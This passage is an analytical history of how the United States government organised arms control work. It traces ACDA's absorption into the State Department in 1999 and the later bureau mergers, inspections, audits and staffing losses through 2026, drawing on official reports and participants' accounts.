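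Meanwhile, the administration needed Helms to release the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he had held in his committee for months. The treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Helms said he would not let it through until Congress passed a law reorganizing the foreign affairs agencies. Government Executive's *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1997) reports that Gore's staff, the National Security Council and the State Department prepared a paper on the options in March. "We want to be responsive to Senator Helms," a senior official said, but denied that this meant accepting his whole plan. Rust later learned that secret talks with Congress had gone on for up to two months, from February to April.

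On 17 April the Senate leadership said it would take up the treaty the following week. The next day the White House announced that the State Department would absorb ACDA within one year and USIA within two, and that USAID would stay separate but report to the Secretary of State. In Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997), Elaine Kamarck, Gore's adviser, called the timing "only coincidence". A Helms spokesman called the plan a huge victory and added that "we've conceded nothing on chemical weapons". On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions that Helms and Senator Joe Biden had negotiated, according to the Clinton Library.

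If there was a bargain, the administration gave up ACDA to get a vote on a treaty that ACDA had done much to produce.

### A price, or what the State Department wanted?

Kamarck said that the administration had been working on consolidation since January 1995. The review did begin then, but the statement is misleading about when the administration decided to merge the agencies, because Gore rejected the merger that winter and Clinton vetoed a version of it in 1996. People who regretted ACDA's abolition provide better evidence of what the State Department wanted. Keeny, writing for the Arms Control Association in 1997, said that the department had sought to eliminate ACDA from the start of the administration. In a 1999 editorial, the association said that both Christopher and Albright were anxious to absorb the agency, which made it "an easy sacrifice" when Helms named his terms.

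People who had opposed each other over the merger agree that it was part of a bargain over the treaty. Ledogar and Rust, who worked for the side that gave way, described the merger as one of the concessions made for the treaty. Thiessen, who worked for Helms, wrote that the senator refused to allow a vote until Clinton agreed to reorganize. Bruce Gregory, who worked for the commission that advised the government on public diplomacy, told ADST that Clinton's memoir also connects the merger to the treaty. None of these men describes being present when the bargain was made, and Thiessen was writing in 2025 to defend the closure of USAID.

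The treaty is by far the most likely reason the White House agreed to the merger that week, after refusing for four years. The State Department's preference explains why it had a plan ready and why Albright did not resist, but not the timing. It is less certain whether ACDA would have survived without the treaty. Helms could have kept blocking nominations, and Holum had concluded that the agency could not do its job with its senior posts empty. A later merger on worse terms was a real possibility.

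### The terms Holum obtained

Albright and Holum explained the plan to employees of all four agencies at a *Town Meeting on Reorganization* on 29 April 1997. Holum told them the thought of being ACDA's last director was painful. He also said he was convinced the merger would strengthen arms control, largely because Albright cared about it and wanted independent advocacy inside her department.

He had reason to get the details in writing, since a later Secretary might not share her view. The terms appeared partly in the White House fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Reorganisation of US Foreign Policy Structure* (1997) and partly in his briefing on the last day. They were:

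- The new under secretary for arms control, in a second role as senior adviser to the President and the Secretary of State, could argue against the Secretary's position at National Security Council meetings.
- The under secretary could communicate with the President, but through the Secretary.
- The staff who reviewed compliance would be attached to the under secretary's own office, to protect the integrity of their reports.
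- The State Department would take over from the National Security Council's staff the job of leading the agencies on nonproliferation, and would have a larger part in leading them on arms control.
- Arms control and nonproliferation would each have a bureau, and the arms control work scattered around the department would move into the new structure.
- The department would add two senior legal posts for arms control.
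- ACDA's technical, verification, compliance and legal work would continue.

Keeny called the merger an "unfriendly takeover" and expected little from these terms. He thought that an under secretary whose budget, personnel and lawyers all belonged to the Secretary could not stay independent for long. Holum himself said on the last day that ACDA had offered its separate view almost by reflex, while an under secretary would have to be sure that an issue was important before opposing the Secretary. Rust thought that if the Secretary sided with a regional bureau, the matter would end there, whereas ACDA could still have taken it to the President.

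### From the plan to the last day

Congress took 18 months to pass the law because of an unrelated dispute over abortion. The House and Senate both approved versions of the reorganization in June 1997 and had settled their differences over it by November. But House leaders tied it to abortion-related restrictions on international family planning aid, and Clinton promised a veto. In October 1998 Congress moved the reorganization into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October. He vetoed the bill containing the family planning restrictions the same day.

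The administration began preparing to merge ACDA into the State Department before the law passed. Employees of the agencies worked on eight task forces during the summer of 1997, and in December Albright made Holum acting under secretary while he remained ACDA's director. Rust, who helped plan the new bureaus, recalled that the planners had to place about 200 people from ACDA and 50 or 60 from the State Department's political-military bureau, and that very little of their work overlapped. Holum also said there was little overlap. ACDA mostly negotiated agreements among many countries, while the State Department mostly pressed individual governments to comply with them. Both men came from ACDA, which may have influenced their view, although by 1999 the agency no longer existed for them to defend.

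ACDA had about 250 employees when it closed, according to Nowels and Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night*. Its four bureaus merged with one from the State Department to form three, covering arms control, nonproliferation, and political-military affairs. Rust reports that nobody lost a job in the merger. Some staff had T-shirts showing an ocean liner marked "ACDA" sinking into a sea marked "State Department". At midnight on 31 March 1999, Holum lost both his titles. The Senate had not yet confirmed him in the new post of under secretary, so he entered the department as a senior adviser.

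### The US Information Agency

USIA followed on 1 October 1999. It was more than 25 times the size of ACDA, with 6,828 employees and a budget of $1.1 billion. Its staff included 2,753 foreign nationals. Since 1953 it had presented American policy and culture to people abroad through radio, libraries, films, exhibitions and exchanges such as the Fulbright Program. Federal law barred it from aiming its programs at Americans, and Congress kept that restriction after the merger.

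The agency was already shrinking. Gilbert Callaway, an assistant to its deputy director until 1995, recalled that it abolished most of its magazines, including the one it had distributed in the Soviet Union for years. Staff in Africa protested that their audiences had no television sets and needed something to read. According to Nowels, supporters of the exchange programs, which build relationships over many years, worried that after the merger a department that handles crises might take the programs' money for something more urgent.

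Gregory's commission had defended USIA's independence, and he described the outcome with regret. ACDA's staff stayed largely together in the new bureaus, but the department spread USIA's work across its whole structure. The new Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy inherited USIA's mission but did not control most of its programs abroad, because most of the money and authority for them went to the regional assistant secretaries, who did not answer to the under secretary. Exchanges had their own bureau, research on foreign public opinion went to the intelligence bureau, and the broadcasters became fully independent.

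Helms strongly supported USIA's information programs and the Voice of America's editorials, and he had not been trying to destroy USIA. Gregory believed that Helms's real targets were USAID and ACDA. He said many observers concluded that Helms "had gone after USAID and hit USIA instead".

### Why USAID escaped

USAID was better equipped to defend itself than ACDA. Atwood, who ran it from 1993 to 1999, had volunteered the entire agency as a test case for Gore's reforms. By his account, its staff cut the time needed to start a project from about 18 months to eight, and Gore gave them an award. Atwood and his press officer also visited newspapers around the country, many of which ran editorials against the merger in 1995. Atwood (2022) recalled that when Christopher told him Gore wanted to study the merger, he called Gore's office and said that if they merged the agency, "you can do it without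 me".

He could also argue that aid work did not belong in the State Department. Career officers had said so in their 1992 study, reasoning that USAID had a different mission, incompatible management systems and projects that needed years to succeed, while the department dealt with crises. The study also recommended absorbing ACDA, which, as Hatch pointed out, had few field operations to give it influence in Washington.

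In 1997 Atwood asked that USAID keep its own budget and contracting system and a senior official at its head, and the White House plan met all three requests. The 1998 Act moved only USAID's press office of about ten people and some administrative work to the State Department. But it also put USAID's head under the direct authority of the Secretary of State and routed USAID's funds through the Secretary.

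USAID survived, but it lost 29 percent of its staff between 1995 and 2000, according to Devex's *The clashes of the 1990s*, and contractors took over much of the work its own people had done. Helms later blocked Atwood's nomination as ambassador to Brazil. The second Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. In May 2026, Atwood said that it still existed on paper and that some 300 of its former staff were working in the State Department.

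## The State Department's arms control bureaus, 1999 to 2009

On 1 April 1999 the State Department put most of ACDA's work into two new bureaus, one for arms control and one for nonproliferation. In 2000, at Congress's insistence, it created a separate bureau for verification and compliance. In 2005 the department merged the Arms Control and Nonproliferation bureaus. ACDA's specialists had fared better than expected in the 1999 merger, but by late 2008 most of the people who had run offices in the two bureaus merged in 2005 had left, although the total number of positions had hardly changed.

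### Three bureaus with overlapping jobs

The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved* describes how the work was divided among three bureaus. The Arms Control bureau negotiated agreements to limit or reduce existing weapons and implemented the agreements already in force. The Nonproliferation bureau tried to keep dangerous weapons away from governments and groups that lacked them. The Bureau of Verification and Compliance judged whether other countries were keeping their commitments. The division was less tidy in practice. All three bureaus reported to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, who during President George W. Bush's first term was John Bolton, an outspoken critic of some past arms control agreements.

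The department had originally planned to handle verification inside the Arms Control bureau. Congress objected for two reasons, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004). The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted a Senate-confirmed official with an "exclusive focus" on verification and an "independent voice", who could speak at the most senior level of the administration. There was also a conflict of interest, because negotiators succeed by reaching agreements and are therefore poorly placed to judge whether an agreement can be verified or whether the other side is keeping it. Within about two years of voting to abolish the separate agency, Congress restored some of verification's separateness by creating, in law, an assistant secretary for verification and compliance with access to all the relevant intelligence.

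The department never put in writing how duties were divided among the three bureaus. In 2004, its Foreign Affairs Manual, which it uses to settle disputes over bureaus' duties, still had no entry for any of them.

### The inspections of 2004

The department's inspector general examined all three bureaus between 3 May and 23 August 2004, five years after the merger, partly to assess the merger. A team of eight interviewed staff and the officials who dealt with them, handed out questionnaires and sampled financial records. Dean Rust, who worked in the Nonproliferation bureau until 2005, objected in *Reorganization Run Amok*, published by the Arms Control Association, that the inspectors all came from the Foreign Service and that none was a specialist in the subject.

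In the State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004), staff of the arms control bureaus said that they had adjusted well to being State Department employees and that absorbing ACDA had caused fewer problems than people had anticipated. The bureaus employed "upwards of 352" civil servants and diplomats, more than ACDA had when it closed, although some of the offices had never belonged to ACDA. Most people thought the bureaus had enough money and enough staff in total, but they complained about how the department had divided the work, and many called the bureaus a "dysfunctional family".

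The Arms Control bureau was "largely in search of work". It still employed several of the people who had negotiated START I and the principal American negotiator on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the only new nuclear treaty since the merger, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, was three pages long, compared with hundreds for START I, and a small group of senior officials had negotiated it. American representatives on the commissions for older treaties now spent a few weeks a year in Geneva instead of several months. The bureau still paid about $590,000 a year for five drivers there to serve visiting delegations.

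The office for strategic negotiations (talks on long-range nuclear forces) had moved over from ACDA almost unchanged because the department expected talks on a START III treaty. They never took place, and the office gradually shrank by half, to eight people. After the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the office responsible for it turned to promoting missile defense. The assistant secretary, Stephen Rademaker, spent much of his time on agreements to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court and concluded eight of them, although this was not his bureau's job. Some younger staff members left, apparently for more challenging work and better prospects. The main exception was the chemical and biological weapons office, the bureau's largest with 15 people. It was busy, and its experts had helped dismantle Libya's chemical weapons program.

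The Nonproliferation bureau had the opposite problem, because its subject had become one of the government's main concerns after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One office coordinated policy on Iran, China, Libya, Iraq, Pakistan, India and North Korea. Its staff worked long hours, and its managers were trying to prevent burnout, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Nonproliferation* (2004). The inspectors also found the career problem that Keeny had feared in 1997. Technical specialists often had skills that did not transfer easily to other jobs, and they managed too few people to be promoted by the usual route.

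The Bureau of Verification and Compliance was ambitious but understaffed. Twenty of its 82 full-time positions were vacant, including half of the twelve in its technology office. From December 2003, most of its staff worked on eliminating Libya's nuclear, chemical and missile programs, and that work went well. But the annual compliance report, a duty inherited from ACDA and one of the main reasons for having the bureau, was badly late. The latest edition covered both 2000 and 2001 and had reached Congress in June 2003.

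The Libyan work also brought back the conflict of interest that Congress had tried to remove. The inspectors noted that the people working out how Libya would disarm would then report on whether those arrangements had been good enough. Verification had gained in other ways, however. Staff told the inspectors that the bureau's intelligence operation was already better than ACDA's had been.

ACDA had kept a reserve for outside research on arms control. The verification bureau said that a reserve of about a million dollars a year survived in the Arms Control bureau's budget, and used this to justify spending $573,000 of the Arms Control bureau's 2002 funds on renovating its own offices. The inspectors doubted that the reserve was meant for this. They also found that both bureaus had made heavy use of ACDA's special power to hire experts, but that some of the people hired appeared to be generalists.

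The bureaus' work overlapped. The Arms Control bureau had been looking for work on South Asia and North Korea, which the Nonproliferation bureau regarded as its own responsibility, and the verification bureau wanted "a voice on every issue". The overlap was visible abroad. At a 2004 meeting to prepare for a review of the NPT, the under secretary, three assistant secretaries and an ambassador all spoke for the United States, and other delegations had to work out whose position counted.

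The inspectors recommended merging the Arms Control and Nonproliferation bureaus. They also wanted to turn the verification bureau into a smaller body that reported directly to the Secretary of State, still under a Senate-confirmed leader. They thought a merger would make better use of idle negotiators while letting the department expand its efforts if multilateral talks revived.

Rust accepted much of this description but blamed Bolton rather than the structure. By his account, Bolton distrusted the Nonproliferation bureau because it sometimes disagreed with him, and he encouraged the other two bureaus to intrude on its work. Rust argued that Bolton could have drawn clear lines of authority if he had wanted them. Rust also doubted that the Arms Control bureau had so little to do, since the administration had endorsed talks on fissile material and stronger norms against chemical and biological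 weapons. If the bureau did need more work, he would have given it some of the Nonproliferation bureau's programs in the former Soviet Union.

The inspectors' evidence on workload is hard to dismiss, because it came from staff who were embarrassed to be idle. But it shows only that there was little to do under that administration's policies. A lack of work is a good reason to close a bureau if its subject has become less important, but not if the government has stopped pursuing it.

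### The decision to merge

On 11 August 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell responded to the draft inspection reports by ordering a task force to plan any changes. The task force disbanded without agreeing on anything. Powell approved the merger anyway in December, shortly before stepping down, and left his successor, Condoleezza Rice, to carry it out. She approved it in principle in early February 2005.

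Albright and Holum, who had designed the 1999 arrangement, tried to stop the merger. On 18 January they wrote to selected members of Congress that it would "undercut nonproliferation". They suggested that the Arms Control bureau was quiet because the administration had put little effort into arms control, and argued that giving a subject less attention was far less serious than "disabling ourselves from ever pursuing it".

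In *Looking Back*, Holum argued that one assistant secretary would have less time for nonproliferation than two had, and that the department would put its main business, relations with other countries, ahead of the issue. He thought this had already happened with India and Pakistan, where American sanctions over their nuclear weapons had dwindled. He also argued that other countries would be less willing to help the United States stop the spread of weapons if it closed the office that worked on limiting existing ones. He suspected that the real motive lay with the department's organizational planners, who had disliked ACDA's bureaus from the beginning because their size and reporting lines did not fit the usual pattern.

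Rice defended the merger by saying that the country was in "a fundamentally new age" and needed to think differently about threats such as the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Other officials told the Arms Control Association that traditional treaties could do nothing about terrorists, or about governments that would sign an agreement and then break it. They called the suggestion of an ideological purge baseless. Robert Joseph, who succeeded Bolton in 2005, said that the merger would reduce duplication, improve resource management and create opportunities for promotion.

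Holum replied to Rice that proliferation had its own bureau because it had been central to the planning of the bureaus in the late 1990s. He was right, but this does not answer the inspectors' finding that people were in the wrong places five years later. His better argument was that a department can move staff from a quiet subject to a busy one, but can move them back later only if they still work there.

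### How the department carried it out

The department sent Congress its plan on 29 July 2005. The Arms Control and Nonproliferation bureaus would merge into the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, with new offices for intercepting weapons shipments, countering terrorists who sought weapons of mass destruction, and long-range planning. The inspectors had advised shrinking the verification bureau, but the plan expanded it and made it responsible for implementing treaties such as START I. State Department officials said that Congress had made this a condition of accepting the merger, according to GAO's *State Department* (2009), a review of the merger by Congress's auditors.

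Joseph announced the new bureau on 12 September 2005. Rust wrote that it began the next day with no implementation plan and no employees in its three new offices. Joseph assigned the reorganization to a panel of four political appointees: the principal deputies from the three existing bureaus and the American ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva. None had experience with a reorganization. They worked from a nine-page paper, with one page on procedure and eight on how to assign staff.

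On 28 September the panel named acting directors for the new bureau's offices. The next day a senior personnel official told the panel by e-mail that it was not following sound management principles and had ignored or misread her office's advice. In October eleven employees asked the department's management to suspend the process. Staff had to state which jobs they wanted before seeing final job descriptions or knowing who would be in charge. The department then added a career official to the panel and let personnel officers and lawyers join its discussions, but it did not suspend the process, and it placed staff in their new positions in November. The panel disbanded by January 2006, and the department finished reorganizing the verification bureau by March.

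Rust's most serious charge is that the panel chose people for political reasons. He reported that it filled seven of the new bureau's twelve directorships with people already working in the two merged bureaus. The other five covered the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), regional issues including Iran and North Korea, and the three new subjects. For these, the panel passed over the bureaus' career civil servants, some of whom had more than 20 years' experience and had run offices before. Three women had led offices before the merger, but none was among the acting directors. Rust also cited a *Washington Post* article in which an official involved in the merger acknowledged that some career employees had lost influence because others saw them as "disloyal".

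Rust was not a neutral witness. He had been acting deputy director of the office that handled the NPT and the IAEA, and he retired on 30 September 2005, two days after the panel announced its choices. GAO later interviewed every member of the panel and confirmed much of what he said about the process, including that it was conducted in near secrecy and without career officials, and that experienced people were passed over. It reported the political motive only as a suspicion among staff. Rust conceded that it was too early to name a specific policy failure, and expected the damage to come in small increments.

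### GAO's audit

Between September 2008 and July 2009, GAO examined the merger by comparing staff lists from before and after it. The table gives GAO's main counts for all the bureaus involved. "Senior executives" covers the top ranks of the Civil Service and the Foreign Service.

| | October 2004 | November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All positions, including contractors and staff on loan | 440 | 434 |
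| Senior executives | 27 | 20 |
| Staff one rank below senior executive | 64 | 80 |
| Civil Service positions | 313 | 307 |
| Civil Service vacancy rate | 10 percent | 17 percent |
| Foreign Service positions | 48 | 43 |
| Foreign Service positions vacant | 8 | 12 |
| Contractors | 30 | 40 |

The department had promised Congress a less top-heavy organization. It cut the number of senior executives, but the rank just below them grew by more, so the total in the top ranks rose from 91 to 100.

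GAO also compared the process with eight practices that it recommends for government mergers, and found that the department had generally followed only one. Two Secretaries of State had openly backed the change. The department partly followed two more, by appointing a team to run the merger and by keeping staff informed. It did not follow the other five:

- involving employees from the start;
- setting out principles to guide decisions;
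- setting goals and a timetable;
- defining a measurable end result;
- holding managers responsible for the change through their performance plans.

Personnel officers had completed a study of the bureaus' workloads in September 2004, but the panel never received it. Perhaps as a result, the merger did not fix the uneven workloads that had prompted it. Two consultants found in May 2006 that three former Nonproliferation offices still had too much work, while many staff thought the Arms Control offices now in the verification bureau still had too little.

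Congress had not asked for a measure of success and the department had not set one, so GAO concluded only that the department could not show that it had met all its objectives. In July 2009, ten years after ACDA closed, the department agreed with GAO's conclusions and promised to add the bureaus' duties to its manual.

### Who left

In the year to September 2006, 12 percent of the new bureau's full-time civil servants retired or otherwise left it, compared with an average of about 8 percent for the department's civil service. The bureau's rate was the highest for it or its predecessors in the five years GAO checked, and GAO thought distrust of the merger may have contributed. But the bureau had only a little over 200 civil service positions, so it lost just eight or nine more people than it would have at the department's average rate.

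Which offices lost staff mattered more than the total number who left. Officials told GAO that the office overseeing the NPT and the IAEA had lost nine of its 14 staff because of the reorganization. This limited the office's ability to monitor the IAEA's technical cooperation program, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Officials said the regional affairs office and the cooperative threat reduction office, which worked to secure leftover Soviet weapons and expertise, had also lost a great deal of knowledge.

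The two merged bureaus had 24 office directors and special representatives in 2004. By October 2008, only five of them still worked anywhere under the under secretary. Some senior officials leave in any four-year period, so the merger cannot explain all 19 departures, and GAO gives no comparable figure for other bureaus. Some knowledge also returned through contractors, since seven of the 38 on the bureaus' 2008 lists had been employees there in 2004.

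The department did not replace these people with diplomats, although it had hoped to attract more. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of the Foreign Service officers in the Nonproliferation bureau won promotion each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. Two officers in the new bureau won promotion between 2006 and 2008. Posts in Iraq and Afghanistan took some officers away, but a department task force found that the more lasting cause was that regional bureaus preferred to reward regional experience and many diplomats did not understand what the arms control bureaus did.

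### What the total hides

The total number of positions, including empty ones, fell only from 440 to 434. But GAO's vacancy figures imply that career employees filled about 322 positions in 2004 and 286 in 2008, a fall of 11 percent. Ten more contractors made up for part of this fall, although many of the contractors did administrative or computer work.

The total also covers every subject, so it would not change if an official who plans the interception of weapons shipments replaced one who knows how inspectors count warheads. The department created offices for terrorism and interception without adding staff, and many of the positions came from arms control. A senior official involved in the merger cited two reductions to GAO as evidence of successful streamlining. The work on strategic arms talks with Russia had gone from three offices with 22 people to one office with four, and the staff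 working on multilateral arms control had fallen from 28 to 18.

It was a reasonable defense of the merger as management. There were no major talks with Russia, and the inspectors had seen what enforced idleness did to skilled negotiators. Keeping 22 of them would have cost money and hurt morale, and some would have left anyway. But the same figures show how little the department had in reserve. The four remaining people could handle the routine work of existing treaties. A new negotiation would need lawyers, weapons experts and people who remembered the reasons for the old inspection rules, and START I was due to expire in December 2009.

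## Rebuilding, shrinking and merging again, 2009 to 2026

In January 2009 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton asked Rose Gottemoeller to negotiate a replacement for START I in less than a year. Gottemoeller spoke fluent Russian and had just spent three years running the Moscow office of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organization. The job took 15 months, compared with nine years and six chief negotiators for START I. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the replacement, New START, in Prague on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired.

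The last of those six was Linton Brooks, who later ran the American nuclear weapons program. In *How to Succeed at Arms Control Despite Tough Odds*, a review of Gottemoeller's memoir, Brooks (2021) wrote that the government's ability to negotiate such a treaty had "completely atrophied" by the time she started. He is an old friend of hers and admits he is not impartial, but he is criticizing the government, and he knew how the earlier system had worked.

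### What the New START negotiators had to relearn

When Brooks led the delegation, the State Department ran the talks, and Washington had an established process called backstopping. The agencies with a stake in the treaty agreed on formal instructions for the delegation, and the National Security Council's staff decided any disputes the agencies could not resolve. Brooks dealt with the White House only to get as many of his delegation as possible into the signing ceremony.

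Gottemoeller, by contrast, worked for the White House. Brooks thought its staff never fully understood how international negotiations work. They acted as if the delegation only had to circulate a draft and collect comments, when it also needed time to think through its approach. The Russian and English texts of a treaty are equally authentic, and making them mean the same thing takes a great deal of work. Other governments see the rank of ambassador as a sign that a negotiator can speak for her government, but the White House never gave Gottemoeller that rank.

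The backstopping committee worked well, and Gottemoeller credited its chair, Lynn Rusten. The departments had few serious disagreements, which Brooks called a rarity. But a routine that depends so much on one experienced chair is easy to lose again.

The delegation in Geneva was in better shape. In her *Opening Statement* (2010) to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Gottemoeller called her team "especially rich in experienced inspectors". She said in her lecture *Nuclear Policy and Negotiations in the 21st Century* that members of the two delegations had inspected each other's missile, submarine and bomber bases several times under START I. They regarded one another as professionals, which helped to build trust. Her team also had far more Russian speakers than Brooks's had.

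Neither Gottemoeller's statement nor Brooks's review gives the number of delegates who had worked at ACDA. The agency had been closed for ten years, and the State Department's office for strategic talks had shrunk to four people. Much of the delegation's experience came from carrying out START I, which inspectors from several departments had worked on since 1994. Officials in Washington had not gained similar practice from any treaty in force in writing instructions and settling disputes between agencies, and Brooks found that they lacked those skills.

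The speed of the talks is a poor measure of the government's capability, because the negotiators could borrow from START I and the Moscow Treaty, and the two presidents had kept the agenda narrow, so Gottemoeller could refuse to discuss missile defense. Even so, the team was short of time. She suggested that the presidents sign the treaty and its main verification provisions and leave the technical annexes for later, but the White House refused. When the Russians stalled on the central limits, she brought Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American military officer, to Geneva to meet his counterpart. The final limits were 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total.

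### The 2010 reorganization

While the treaty was being finished, Clinton announced another reorganization of the bureaus, which took effect in October 2010. Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus* reported that it affected fewer than 35 people, out of about 225 in the nonproliferation bureau and 100 in the verification bureau. The verification bureau, which had acquired the work on strategic treaties in 2005, now also took over the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the test ban and a proposed treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. It was renamed the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The nonproliferation bureau kept the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention.

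The department wanted negotiators and verification experts in one bureau to build verification into agreements from the beginning. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected. He wanted a "wall of separation" between the officials who negotiate agreements and those who verify them, because senators need to trust the verifiers' judgment when they vote on a treaty. Congress had created a separate verification bureau in 2000 for much the same reason, but this time it let the 15-day review period run out without acting.

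Negotiation and verification were already no longer separate by then. Throughout the New START talks, Gottemoeller was both the chief negotiator and the assistant secretary in charge of verification and compliance, so she led the bureau responsible for judging whether her own treaty could be verified. It is difficult to tell whether this arrangement affected any judgments. The department's 2014 finding against Russia under the INF Treaty does not resolve the question, because the officials were not assessing their own work.

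The change did little to address the staffing problem. Holum wrote in 2013 that the Obama administration had not adequately dealt with the damage from the earlier mergers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025). The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance*, which covered events up to March 2014, recommended a "comprehensive, multiyear workforce development plan". It also recommended opening mid-level posts at the bureau's overseas delegations to civil servants, which would give specialists some of the experience that diplomats routinely get.

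The inspectors asked the nonproliferation bureau for a multiyear workforce plan too, along with a study to make sure that federal employees, not contractors, were doing work that only the government should do. The inspector general lists these recommendations as implemented, which means the department produced the plans and made the changes to the inspectors' satisfaction. The listing doesn't show how many specialists the bureaus then recruited or kept.

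### From the first Trump administration to 2024

The bureaus had less to negotiate after 2017. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, calls the first Trump administration "noticeably negative toward arms control" compared with those before and after it. In four years the United States left the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

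In September 2021, eight months after that administration ended, Brooks wrote that the United States would have to be much better prepared for the next negotiation and would need to rebuild a capability that "used to exist within the government's career force", above all at the State Department. He also thought this capability had atrophied before 2009, so his judgment doesn't show how much of the damage occurred under that administration. He did see the number of career officials with first-hand experience of Russia rising again, thanks to inspections and growing contact between the two governments.

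Those contacts soon shrank. President Biden extended New START in 2021 for the full five years the treaty allowed, and American and Russian officials met three times in a new strategic stability dialogue. The United States broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. These dates come from the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

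### The 2025 merger

On 22 April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would cut the department's staff in the United States by 15 percent and reduce its bureaus and offices from 734 to 602. He blamed a "bloated bureaucracy that stifles innovation". His plan put arms control and nonproliferation into a single bureau under one assistant secretary instead of two. The merger took effect in July and created the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

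This merger went further than the one in 2005, which had left verification in its own bureau. Lugar had objected to one assistant secretary overseeing both negotiation and verification, and now one assistant secretary oversaw both of those and nonproliferation. The under secretary's responsibilities also grew from three bureaus to five, and the additions included counterterrorism and international narcotics. Kimball (2025) reported in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that current and former officials expected senior people to have less time for arms control as a result. They also worried that cuts and retirements would reduce the number of specialists those senior people rely on.

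### How many specialists left?

On 11 July 2025, the State Department laid off 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). It expected a total of nearly 3,000 people to leave under the reorganization. By March 2026, more than 3,800 people had left since President Trump took office, including ordinary retirements, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

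Those figures cover the whole department, and most of the people counted did not work on arms control. The published accounts of the arms control cuts list the offices and subjects affected, but none includes a headcount.

Mark Goodman, a scientist who had retired that February after 30 years of nuclear policy work at the department, gave the most detailed list in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), published by a group of former national security officials. He wrote that the department had eliminated:

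- the entire office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy, which handled the Conference on Disarmament and the UN's disarmament bodies;
- the nonproliferation bureau's policy coordination office, which led work on the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea;
- a counterpart office in the European bureau.

An unsigned account in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) lists much the same losses, but its wording is so close to Goodman's that it should not count as separate evidence. It adds that the office for multilateral nonproliferation diplomacy was not directly affected.

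Alexandra Bell, who had worked on arms control at the department and now heads the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that it had cut key experts on nuclear testing, nuclear verification and fissile material. The news item that quotes her, excerpted by the trade association OAIMA, also mentions senior officials in charge of chemical weapons issues. A laid-off officer told *The Foreign Service Journal* that the cuts had hit an office that tried to keep weapons-related materials from Iran and terrorist groups, while equivalent offices in the same bureau lost nobody.

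The department could choose whom to lay off so precisely because it had just rewritten its layoff rules. In June 2025 it divided its domestic offices into nearly 800 "competitive areas", the units within which employees compete to keep their jobs (Defense One, 2025). This made it easier to remove a particular office or even one person. Under broader areas, an expert whose office closed might have moved to a related office. Goodman complained that the new areas left people with nowhere to go.

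The number of specialists lost may well have been small compared with the department's total, but arms control has never employed many people. The two bureaus had about 325 in 2010, spread over many subjects, so a dozen departures can leave the department with no expert in one of those subjects. Goodman's claim that no one with the necessary experience remained for the Geneva meetings is plausible, though he had left five months before the layoffs and was angry about them.

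### The administration's defense

Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno defended the changes before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) called the merger "long overdue" and said that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and that their work was now integrated. The 2004 inspectors, who had no stake in the present administration, had recommended a similar merger, which supports his case.

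He also listed what the new bureau had achieved in just over six months:

- One agreement on civil nuclear cooperation had taken effect, and negotiators had finished talks with five more partners.
- Partners had signed five memorandums and two intergovernmental agreements on nuclear power.
- Visa denials to protect sensitive technology had more than doubled in 2025, mostly for Chinese nationals.
- The bureau had sent more than 100 diplomatic protests or requests to stop shipments that could help build illicit missiles.
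- It had prevented the diversion of technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

These activities are real, but nearly all of them concern nonproliferation and nuclear trade. On arms control, DiNanno said that the United States was "in the process of engaging" other nuclear powers, but he reported no negotiation. He also did not show that the merger produced the results. The visa figure covers all of 2025, half of which came before the merger, and the nuclear agreements served an executive order that gave them priority. He did not mention the layoffs in his account of the bureau's work or say who was now doing the jobs that Goodman and Bell described.

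His testimony gives some support to the officials who had worried about senior attention. He called arms control "only one part of my portfolio", which included a combined budget of $9.1 billion, antidrug helicopters in Latin America and the listing of terrorist groups.

Critics reply that the damage is to preparation, which doesn't show up in a list of results. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) describes a loss of "pre-negotiation capacity", meaning trained people, routines and professional relationships. Brooks had found the same things missing in 2009, under a president who badly wanted a treaty.

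### The expiry of New START

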